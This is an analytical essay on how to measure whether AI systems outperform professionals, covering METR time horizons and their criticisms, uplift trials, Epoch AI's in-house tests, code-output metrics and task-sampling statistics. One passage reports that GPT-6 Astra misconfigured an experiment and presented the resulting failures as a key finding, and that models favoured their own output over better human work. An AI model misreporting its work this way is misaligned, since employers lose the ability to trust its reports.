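An AI system with an eight-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, so the horizon does not mean that the system can do a professional's working day. METR's calculation also ignores how long the AI takes. If the day consists of eight separate one-hour tasks, each with an 86% chance of success, the chance of completing all of them is 0.86⁸, or about 30%, assuming that success on one does not affect the others.

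The human times also come from people new to the project, and in METR's small comparison such people took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At those ratios, a maintainer would finish an eight-hour task in 27 to 96 minutes. The system's horizon on a company's own code could therefore be much shorter when measured in its employees' time.

METR explains that the tasks in its suite are self-contained, so they mostly leave out parts of a working day such as asking a client what a request means or agreeing on a plan with colleagues.

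### Estimates before the November update

In January 2026, METR recalculated the horizons of 14 models with the enlarged suite. The table includes three of these estimates and a later one for Claude Opus 4.6, discussed in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| o3 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
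| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is wide because the suite had few tasks hard enough to test its limit. Of the 19 software tasks estimated to take a human more than eight hours, it succeeded at least some of the time on 14 but reliably on only four.

The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. At the start of January, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gave Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon as 4 hours 50 minutes. The enlarged task suite raised that estimate by 11%, raised GPT-5's by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. These changes made progress look faster. Since 2023, the horizon had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones.

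### METR's update of November 2026

The longest tasks in the January suite took people about 30 hours, which is too short to measure a horizon of a week. On November 20, 2026, METR published new results from a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), focuses on abilities that matter for automating AI research, so it covers only part of what programmers do.

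Progress remained rapid on tasks that a computer can check. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This agrees well with the earlier estimates. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, and growth at the reported rate gives about 37 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

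METR estimated most of the human times in the new suite instead of measuring them. The 40-hour "week" therefore depends on estimates, which can be far off, as they were for the SWE-bench Verified tasks that METR's contractors timed. If every estimate were twice the true time, the real horizon would be 20 hours. The doubling time would stay the same, because such an error changes every model's horizon by the same factor.

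The update also included tasks that call for judgement, and here the models did much worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them:

- Designing an evaluation. Models had to propose new tests of AI that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff scored the proposals. The staff did not consider a single one useful.
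- Scoring philosophical arguments. Models rated the quality of arguments and did worse than people.

METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated models "clearly below the bar". Its staff still found none of the designs useful, so the bar was presumably lower than what METR would need to use one. Scoring human designs in the same way would make the result easier to interpret, since human work can also fall short in such reviews, as it often did in METR's SWE-bench study.

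The suite contains few judgement tasks, so it gives little evidence of how fast models are improving at this kind of work. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been sceptical of predictions based on benchmarks, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised that models did badly on them.

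### Criticisms of the time horizon

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, question METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks in METR's January suite. They fitted a flexible curve, rather than a straight line, to convert human time into difficulty for AI, and used the same curve for all the systems.

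The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. A 20-minute task was therefore barely harder for AI than a 4-minute one. A system whose horizon grew from 3 to 30 minutes improved much less than one whose horizon grew from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both improved tenfold on METR's scale.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their method on groups of tasks they had left out when fitting the curve, and it predicted success better than METR's method. The improvement came largely from older systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the two methods gave almost the same results. The criticism therefore applies more to the earlier part of the trend than to recent estimates.

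METR's researchers had already tried flexible curves, but they fitted a separate one for each AI system and found no improvement over straight lines. Nguyen and Fithian think their curve did better because all the systems share it. They also warn that the relationship could change again for tasks longer than those in the January suite. If the relationship is unusually flat between, say, 30 and 60 hours, a small improvement could add many hours to a model's horizon, and the November estimates lie in that range.

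The formula for the curve matters less if the aim is only to rank models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and compares it with a formula in which success decays exponentially with human time. Both methods gave similar rankings and roughly similar horizons. The horizons still depended on the puzzles and the human baseline, so they summarize performance on one benchmark rather than a fixed property of a model.

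Another criticism concerns the estimates of how long people need for the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in these estimates. METR leaves out failed human attempts, arguing that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty. Including these attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because an attempt that fails after six hours suggests that the task may take longer than that. METR's choice therefore probably makes AI look somewhat weaker.

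ErnestScribbler also found that a consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so an eight-hour horizon could really be 3.5 or 18 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If so, their times would be too short for an average professional, which would make the longest horizons too low.

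### Are the tasks too neat?

The most far-reaching objection is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates derived from METR's results with data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. According to Faisal, Naam estimates that the real-world horizon at an 80% success rate is about 9 minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. The estimates derived from METR's results are about 6 hours for Google (41 times as long) and about 9 hours for OpenAI (33 times as long).

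Naam took the long estimates from an extrapolation that converts scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capability into METR horizons, not from METR's own measurements. The companies may also have counted time differently. If their employees estimated how long they themselves would need, their familiarity with the code could alone account for a factor of 5 to 18, by METR's ratios. A 33-fold gap would then shrink to between about 2-fold and 7-fold. That would still be a large difference, and OpenAI reports that its models do less well on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite.

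METR largely accepts the point about realism. It has warned that a horizon of a given length does not mean people can hand over all shorter tasks to AI, partly because some work is worth automating only if the system almost never fails. METR has also tested other fields, and according to Nguyen and Fithian, its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the time people needed was a poor guide to whether AI could answer questions about videos. The judgement tasks in the November update are a further response, but there are too few of them to produce a horizon for such work.

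The time horizon is therefore most useful for tracking progress on well-specified software tasks. It does not directly show whether AI outperforms professionals, because failed human attempts do not lower the human score. METR uses only the times of successful human attempts, then measures how often the AI succeeds. If three out of four engineers fail a task, it can still have a valid human time, and an AI system that solves it half the time would have outperformed them.

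### Repeated attempts

The chance of at least one success rises quickly with the number of attempts. For k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a system has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Scored this way, it would seem to solve most of its tasks even though most of its attempts fail. But an employer wants one solution, so something has to pick a correct one from the five candidates. Choosing at random would bring the success rate back to 30%. At the 2024 Olympiad, OpenAI's o1-ioi often failed to select its best programs.

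Imperfect checking gives a result between the 30% success rate of a single attempt and the 83% rate of five attempts with a perfect checker. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of right solutions and 20% of wrong ones, and the system makes up to five attempts, stopping when the checker accepts a solution. On each attempt, the checker accepts a right solution with probability 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and a wrong one with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The user ends up with a right solution 61% of the time, a wrong one 32% of the time and nothing 7% of the time. If the checker rejected every wrong solution, the user would get a right one 79% of the time.

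Real attempts are not independent either, because a system that misunderstands a task once will probably misunderstand it again. In METR's data, all of an AI system's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the figure would be only about 60% if the runs were independent.

Suppose a system always solves 20% of its tasks, solves another 20% half the time and never solves the remaining 60%. Its average success rate is 30%, as before. With five attempts at each task, it will solve nearly all of the second group but still none of the third, so the share of tasks solved rises only to 39%. Researchers have to measure the benefit of repeated attempts by running the system several times on each task, because they cannot calculate it from the average success rate.

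A fair comparison gives professionals and AI systems the same access to tests and the same chance to revise their answers. A programmer who runs the tests, sees a failure and revises the code has made several attempts, even if the study records only one. That programmer should be compared with an AI system that also has several attempts and access to the tests, not with one that must submit its first answer.

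### Cost per solved task

Attempts cost money, and so does checking them. If the system keeps trying until it succeeds, its attempts are independent and the checker makes no mistakes, the average cost is

cost per solved task = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ p

Suppose a professional who costs $100 an hour can do a task in two hours, for $200. An AI attempt costs $5 and succeeds 30% of the time.

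| How each attempt is checked | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
|---|---:|---:|
| Automated tests, at no extra cost | $5 | $17 |
| A professional spends 20 minutes | $38 | $128 |
| A professional spends 33 minutes | $60 | $200 |
| A professional spends 45 minutes | $80 | $267 |

The AI system is far cheaper if tests can check its work, but it is no longer cheaper once a professional has to spend 33 minutes checking each attempt. Cheaper models would hardly help, because most of the cost is the professional's time. A more reliable system would help much more. With a success rate of 90% and a 20-minute check, a solved task costs about $43, of which $37 pays for checking.

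If failures tend to repeat, it may be better to stop early. When attempts are independent, a second attempt with a 20-minute check costs $38 and has a 30% chance of saving the professional's $200, so it is worth $60 on average. For the system that never solves 60% of its tasks, a second attempt has only a 7% chance of success after a first failure. That attempt is worth about $14, less than the $38 it costs, so the professional should take over.

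Missed errors can cost more than all the attempts together. Suppose the reviewer in the 20-minute case accepts every correct solution and 10% of the wrong ones, each of which costs $1,000 to fix later. About 19% of the accepted solutions would be wrong, and the average cost per task, including repairs, would rise from $128 to $293. The professional also makes mistakes, so a real comparison would have to include the cost of those.

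The same calculation can be made for web search. Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% on GAIA at about $4 per question, or about $6 per correct answer. People needed 6 to 17 minutes per question, which at $100 an hour comes to between $11 and $32 per correct answer, allowing for wrong answers. The AI system is cheaper if nobody checks its answers. If a person spends five minutes checking each one, its cost rises to about $19 per correct answer, which is more than people cost on the easiest questions but less than on the hardest.

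## Trials and measurements in working organisations

A professional who uses AI has to give it instructions and check its work, so the time it saves is hard to predict from a benchmark. To measure the savings, researchers have to study people doing their own jobs. Their studies address three separate questions:

- Does AI make a professional faster? Researchers call this effect uplift.
- Can AI replace the professional on a task, by producing work that the employer would accept without corrections?
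- How much of the output does AI produce?

The answers can differ even for a single task. Suppose a change to a program takes a programmer ten hours without AI:

| What happens | Code written by AI | Programmer's time | Does AI replace the programmer? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| AI writes the change, but the programmer has to find and correct its mistakes | 95% | 11 hours | No |
| AI finds the cause of a fault, and the programmer writes the repair | 0% | 5 hours | No |
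| AI writes a change that needs no corrections | 100% | 15 minutes | Yes |

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the time it saves, since AI slows the programmer down in the first row while writing nearly all the code, and halves the time in the second while writing none. Replacing a person on one task may also save little time overall. If the task in the third row had taken half an hour instead of ten hours, the programmer would save only 15 minutes of a 40-hour week.

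### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 developers to work on open-source projects they knew well. On average, the developers had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

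Each developer listed real bugs and improvements to work on and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool and mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers submitted their changes for the project's usual review and reported how long they had worked, including any corrections after the review.

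This design avoids a common problem with measures such as lines of code. The developers had defined the tasks before the coin flip, so they could not seem more productive by splitting a task in two or writing longer code. The researchers calculated the effect of AI as

change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Tasks took an estimated 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. At that rate, a task that takes two hours without AI takes about 2 hours 23 minutes with it.

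The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%. A company that had only surveyed these developers would have concluded that AI saved them a fifth of their time.

To find out why AI had slowed the developers down, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings and considered 20 possible causes. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other nine. Several likely causes were specific to this kind of work, in which experts maintain large projects with strict standards. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although all received basic training.

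Chance can also have a large effect on the result of a trial with 16 developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the change in time could range from −55% to +193% across repeated trials if their results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials. That range depends heavily on the comparison with other fields, but it is a good reason not to treat 19% as a general figure for programmers.

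The models in the trial are now far out of date. The trial also did not test whether AI could do the tasks alone, so it did not show that these developers were better programmers than the AI. Its most durable finding is that experienced people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time.

### The tasks that developers kept back

METR started a second trial in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. They worked on more than 800 tasks from 143 projects, and a coin flip again determined when they could use AI.

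| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, so the results are compatible with AI making no difference or slowing people down. But METR (2026) considers the data unreliable and thinks AI probably helped these developers more than the figures indicate.

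By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the coin flip would have meant doing half their tasks without it. Among those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

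A trial can greatly understate the time AI saves if developers withhold tasks on which it helps. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the others, so the total falls from 40 hours to 25, or by 37.5%. If the developer withholds four of the tasks on which AI helps, the total for the remaining six falls from 24 hours to 21, or by only 12.5%, although AI's effect on each task is the same.

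Other problems made the times hard to interpret. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran an agent on one task and worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long each had taken. A few said the quality of their work depended on whether they had used AI.

The difference between the two trials' results can't be attributed to progress in AI alone, because six of the original developers did not take part in the second trial and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The lower pay probably made people less willing to work without AI. METR still thinks that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it describes its data as very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

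*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) looked for signs of the missing tasks in the published data. AI reduced task time by 6% across all developers. The reduction was 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained the most saved an estimated 25%.

TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that AI would have helped them about as much as it helped the biggest gainers in the data. This raised the estimated reduction to 20%. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect, but the true effect could be larger because nobody recorded times for the missing tasks.

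### A trial in which everyone uses AI

METR's November 2026 pilot avoided this problem by giving everyone the same task, speeding up a fine-tuning script, so participants couldn't withhold the tasks on which AI helps most. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI.

METR reports the advantage of Fable 5 as a 1.8-fold speedup (8 hours ÷ 4.4 hours). This refers to the time people needed to reach one particular level of performance, not to how fast their scripts ran.

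Because the pilot had no group without AI, it did not measure how much either model speeds up a programmer. If people were slower with Opus 4.6 than without AI, a 1.8-fold improvement over Opus 4.6 might leave them only slightly faster than they would be unaided. That seems unlikely in 2026, but the pilot did not test it. The pilot also covered only one task, on which a computer can easily measure performance.

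Using more tasks would make the results more general. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, another LessWrong post, proposes measuring how long people take on a fixed set of tasks with the latest AI. Testing each new model on 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a field such as cybersecurity. But the proposal relies on estimates of how long the tasks would take without AI, and such estimates can be several times too low, as METR found when it timed contractors on SWE-bench tasks.

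### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, from February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho reports that the best AI agents of the time failed every task he tried to hand them from his own work.

Epoch AI repeated the test on a larger scale in October. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

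Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met mostly the easier requirements. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement.

One task was to run a small experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. An employer would have to find the mistake and have someone rerun the experiment, even if everything else in the report was sound.

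In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic and received many examples of Epoch AI's style. It put so much information into the graphic that readers would have struggled to follow it. An Epoch AI designer doing the same task produced a clean, simple chart.

In a test of newer models reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. This difference suggests that a general index may be a poor guide to choosing a model for a particular job. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

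On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out key findings. They also chose their own output over better human work, which is a good reason to have people do the grading.

No model met the standard on any task in the October results, but Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task before publishing them because Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work. If Epoch AI removes each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always be ones that AI fails, however many AI has already taken over.

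The result also depends on which professionals the models have to match. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre but fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee.

Employees' first drafts may also fall short of the standard, as human work did in METR's study of SWE-bench repairs. To compare Epoch AI's staff with the models directly, graders would have to score first drafts from both without knowing who produced them.

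These scores also don't measure whether AI makes Epoch AI's staff faster. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements could save hours if the remaining faults are easy to see and fix, but starting again may be quicker if one of them is a badly designed experiment.

### How much code AI writes

Many organisations have records of how much code their programmers produce, so output is easier to measure than the uplift from AI. Epoch AI analysed pull requests by 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, whose code is public. The pull requests were merged between April 2025 and June 2026.

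Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to make each change without AI. Epoch AI took the median estimate for each change and added up the hours for each contributor on each day. The method came from METR, which had used it on 5,305 of its staff's sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, according to METR's *Notes*.

| Quarter | Days of work by one contributor | Days with at least 12 hours of estimated effort | Days with at least 24 hours |
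|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April to June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July to September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The first and last quarters are incomplete. In the last quarter, about 69 of the 844 days had at least 24 hours of estimated effort, more than anyone could do in a day without help. The first quarter's 2.0% comes from only two days, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the increase.

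The estimates are rough. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. If all the estimates were double the true figure, a "24-hour" day would contain 12 hours of work, which is long but possible. Epoch AI also had to infer from the project's records when people had done the work. Someone who worked on a change all week and recorded it only on Friday would appear to have done five days' work in one.

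Epoch AI regards the figures as only an upper limit on the time saved, because people choose different work when AI makes some tasks faster. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) explains this with an engineer who works eight hours a day, writing four documents and four pull requests that take an hour each. When AI halves the time for a pull request, the engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

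METR calculates the uplift in two ways:

uplift on the old tasks = 8 hours without AI ÷ 6 hours with AI = 1.33

uplift on the new tasks = 12 hours without AI ÷ 8 hours with AI = 1.5

The first figure uses the four documents and four pull requests of the old working day, and the second uses the new day's output. The gain in value should be between the two if the engineer chooses tasks sensibly. The first figure leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster. The second is too high because the engineer would not have written eight pull requests a day without AI.

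These measures differ more when AI saves more time. In METR's second example, AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one. The uplift is 67% on the old tasks and 200% on the new ones, while the gain in value is 124% under METR's assumptions about what the engineer's work is worth. The estimates for Codex are similar in method to the new-task figure, because they are based on how long today's output would have taken without AI.

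In an extreme case, people do a task only because AI has made it easy, which METR calls a "Cadillac task". *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) gives examples from METR's staff, such as a tool that diagrams the dependencies among all the tasks in a project. Such a tool may be nice to have, but counting the days it would have taken to write by hand greatly exaggerates its value.

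Kwa, a METR researcher, tries to convert code output into uplift. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. One of Kwa's models is

uplift = (growth in code output)^(share of working time spent on code before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time on code, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.8; if they spent a quarter, it is 8^0.25, or about 1.7. The formula assumes that AI does not help with their other work and that a line of code is worth as much as before.

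The second assumption is doubtful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, although the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. If the same is true at Anthropic, useful output grew 4.4-fold rather than eightfold. After allowing for AI helping less with the most important code as well, Kwa estimates an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree.

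People's own estimates could cover the value of their work as well as its speed, and METR's *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (2026) asked about the two separately. The median estimates from 349 technical workers were that they produced between 1.4 and 2 times as much value with AI. METR doubts that the gains are this large, and its first trial had already shown that such estimates can differ greatly from measured times.

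The share of code that AI writes is an even worse measure of how far it has replaced programmers. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. "Steer or contribute" could mean a one-line instruction or a full day of repairs, so the figure does not show how much work people still did.

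The other 12% of changes could also be a much smaller share of the work. If 12 of every 100 changes would each take a person an hour, and the remaining 88 would each take ten, AI would be handling 12 of 892 hours of work on its own, or just over 1%.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its overall AI progress, despite the large amount of AI-written code. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR's 11-week assessment included interviews with about 15 employees, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI.

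That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. A company's progress also depends on its computing power and research ideas, so neither company's result shows how much AI helps an individual programmer.

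### Professional search

There is much less field evidence about professional search. The medical and legal tests described earlier used records or questions that researchers prepared, and compared AI with people instead of measuring how much AI helped them. Epoch AI's research tasks are closer to everyday work, but they combine finding information with analysis and writing.

A library could adapt METR's trial by randomly choosing which requests a librarian handles with AI. But measuring only time would be misleading. The programmers in METR's trial had to get their changes through review, which limited how much quality they could give up for speed. A search has no equally reliable check, because nobody sees the documents it missed. Suppose a librarian normally spends ten hours on a request and finds 90 of 100 relevant studies, but with AI spends six hours and finds 80. The librarian has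 saved 40% of the time but missed twice as many studies, and may believe the search was just as good.

AI's share of the output would also be misleading here. Suppose AI finds 90 relevant studies and the librarian would have found 85 alone, including 80 of the same ones. AI found almost 95% of the 95 studies on the final list, but it added only ten that the librarian would have missed.

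## How many kinds of task a claim of general superiority must cover

Every result so far concerns part of a professional's work, but general superiority means doing better than professionals across the whole range of an occupation's tasks. To test for it, researchers need to sample from a task frame, a list of all the kinds of task in the occupation. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, is a good place to start.

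### What developers and librarians do

O*NET OnLine, the database's public website, lists 17 tasks for software developers. The table groups them and roughly matches each group with the tests described so far.

| Tasks on the list | Number | Existing tests |
|---|---:|---|
| Designing, developing and modifying software | 2 | SWE-bench, DeepSWE, ProgramBench and many others |
| Testing software, handling system data, monitoring equipment, coordinating installation | 4 | Parts of Terminal-Bench and ITBench-AA |
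| Analysing user needs, conferring with colleagues and customers, writing project reports | 5 | A few simulated offices |
| Recommending new systems, setting performance standards, choosing hardware, supervising programmers, training users | 6 | Little or nothing |

Most of the evidence about programming therefore concerns 2 of the 17 tasks. The list doesn't include the hours spent on each task, so those two may still take up much of a programmer's week.

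The list also divides the work unevenly. Supervising programmers appears in two nearly identical entries, while reviewing a colleague's code has no entry of its own. A single entry for modifying existing software covers both the one-line repair to Django's username check and ten years of maintaining a bank's payment system. Benchmarks test single changes like the Django repair, but they rarely test whether a system can work for years with the results of its own changes. Before using the list as a task frame, researchers would have to ask working developers to split the broad entries and add the missing ones.

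Some newer tests do include finding out what to build. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 programming assignments in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only some of the requirements. The agent gets a brief note and has to ask the right colleagues for the rest. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the requested changes but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Giving two of the models all the requirements at the start raised their share of passed tests by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments. Asking questions was therefore only part of the difficulty. Agents also lost track of requirements they had already collected, and 31% of the requirements they reported as finished failed their tests. The abstract gives no score for professionals, who might also miss requirements when working with unfamiliar colleagues.

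For librarians, O*NET OnLine's *Librarians and Media Collections Specialists* lists 30 tasks, of which only four are mainly about finding information:

- answering patrons' reference questions from standard sources
- working out what a patron needs and helping to find it
- locating unusual information on request
- compiling lists of materials on a subject

BrowseComp resembles the search for unusual information, and the medical screening tests cover part of compiling a list. Tests rarely start with a patron who cannot quite explain what he wants. The other 26 tasks include cataloguing, teaching classes, negotiating with vendors and setting up projectors. An AI system that beat every librarian at all four search tasks would support the claim that AI searches better than librarians, but not the claim that it is a better librarian. Patent searchers and people who compile medical reviews do different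 jobs, so claims about them need their own task lists.

### Where the number 59 comes from

Testing every kind of task on a long list would be very expensive, but a random sample can support a claim about the whole list. Suppose an AI system does better than professionals on 95% of the kinds of task in an occupation. If researchers draw n kinds at random, the chance that it wins on all of them is

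0.95ⁿ

For 58 draws this is 5.1%, and for 59 it is 4.9%. A system that won on fewer than 95% of kinds would have an even smaller chance of winning all 59. If it does win all 59, researchers can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that it wins on at least 95% of the kinds on the list. Other claims need other numbers:

| Claim: the AI wins on at least | Random draws needed, all of them wins |
|---:|---:|
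| 50% of kinds | 5 |
| 80% of kinds | 14 |
| 90% of kinds | 29 |
| 95% of kinds | 59 |
| 99% of kinds | 299 |

Researchers can't make the 95% claim if there is even one loss among the 59. To allow for one loss, they have to plan for a sample of 93 from the start.

The figure of 59 applies to long lists, such as one that splits O*NET's broad entries into hundreds of narrower kinds. For a list of 30 tasks, 23 random draws are enough. With only 17 tasks, winning on 16 is 94%, so a claim of at least 95% requires testing all 17 and winning on every one.

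Each of the 59 wins also needs its own experiment. If a system solves 72.5% of the tasks of one kind and professionals solve 60%, it takes about 110 tasks to show that the lead is not due to chance, by the method used earlier for 40 tasks. Covering all 59 kinds would take 6,490 tasks. At seven hours each, the average in GDPval, one human attempt at every task would take 45,430 hours, or about 23 years of full-time work. If the system solved 90% instead, about 15 tasks of each kind would be enough, and the human attempts would take about three years. Both estimates are minimums, because tests of that size would still miss a real lead about half the time.

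### Why easily graded tasks are not a random sample

The calculation assumes that every kind of task on the list is equally likely to be chosen. But benchmark designers usually choose tasks that a computer can grade, and AI systems tend to do best on those tasks.

Suppose a job has 1,000 kinds of task, and a computer can easily grade 400 of them. The AI system wins on all 400 but on only 200 of the other 600, or 60% overall. A researcher who draws 59 kinds from the gradable 400 will see 59 wins and wrongly conclude that the system wins on at least 95% of the kinds of task in the job. Testing all 400 would make the researcher more confident in that wrong conclusion. In a random draw of 59 from the full 1,000, the system would win about 35.

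Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, measured how far existing benchmarks are from a random sample. They collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and had GPT-5 match a sample of those tasks to O*NET's descriptions of work. GPT-5's matches agreed with human annotators' matches about 90% of the time in a check of 90 examples.

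The benchmarks were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical occupations, which employ 7.6% of American workers. The researchers estimate that management work is 88% digital, but it accounted for only 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and accounted for 0.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to convenience, since designers favour work with clear instructions and easily checked results.

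Ease of grading also affects training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics. AI companies have deliberately worked on these fields, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check. The fourth measure, WeirdML, also consists of programming tasks but showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Easy grading may therefore help AI progress in a field, but it does not guarantee it.

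### Counting tasks, hours and losses

Even a complete set of results can support different verdicts, as the earlier ten-task example showed. Suppose researchers test all 100 kinds of task in an imaginary senior developer's job:

| Part of the job | Kinds of task | Kinds the AI wins | Share of the developer's hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing and changing code | 40 | 38 | 20% |
| Testing and running systems | 25 | 20 | 15% |
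| Requirements and design | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Review, supervision and training | 15 | 2 | 35% |
| Total | 100 | 66 | 100% |

The AI system wins on 66 of the 100 kinds of task. If each kind within a part of the job takes the same time, those 66 take up only 45% of the developer's hours. The AI does not win on the other 34 kinds, and each of them is a counterexample to the claim that it is better at everything a developer does.

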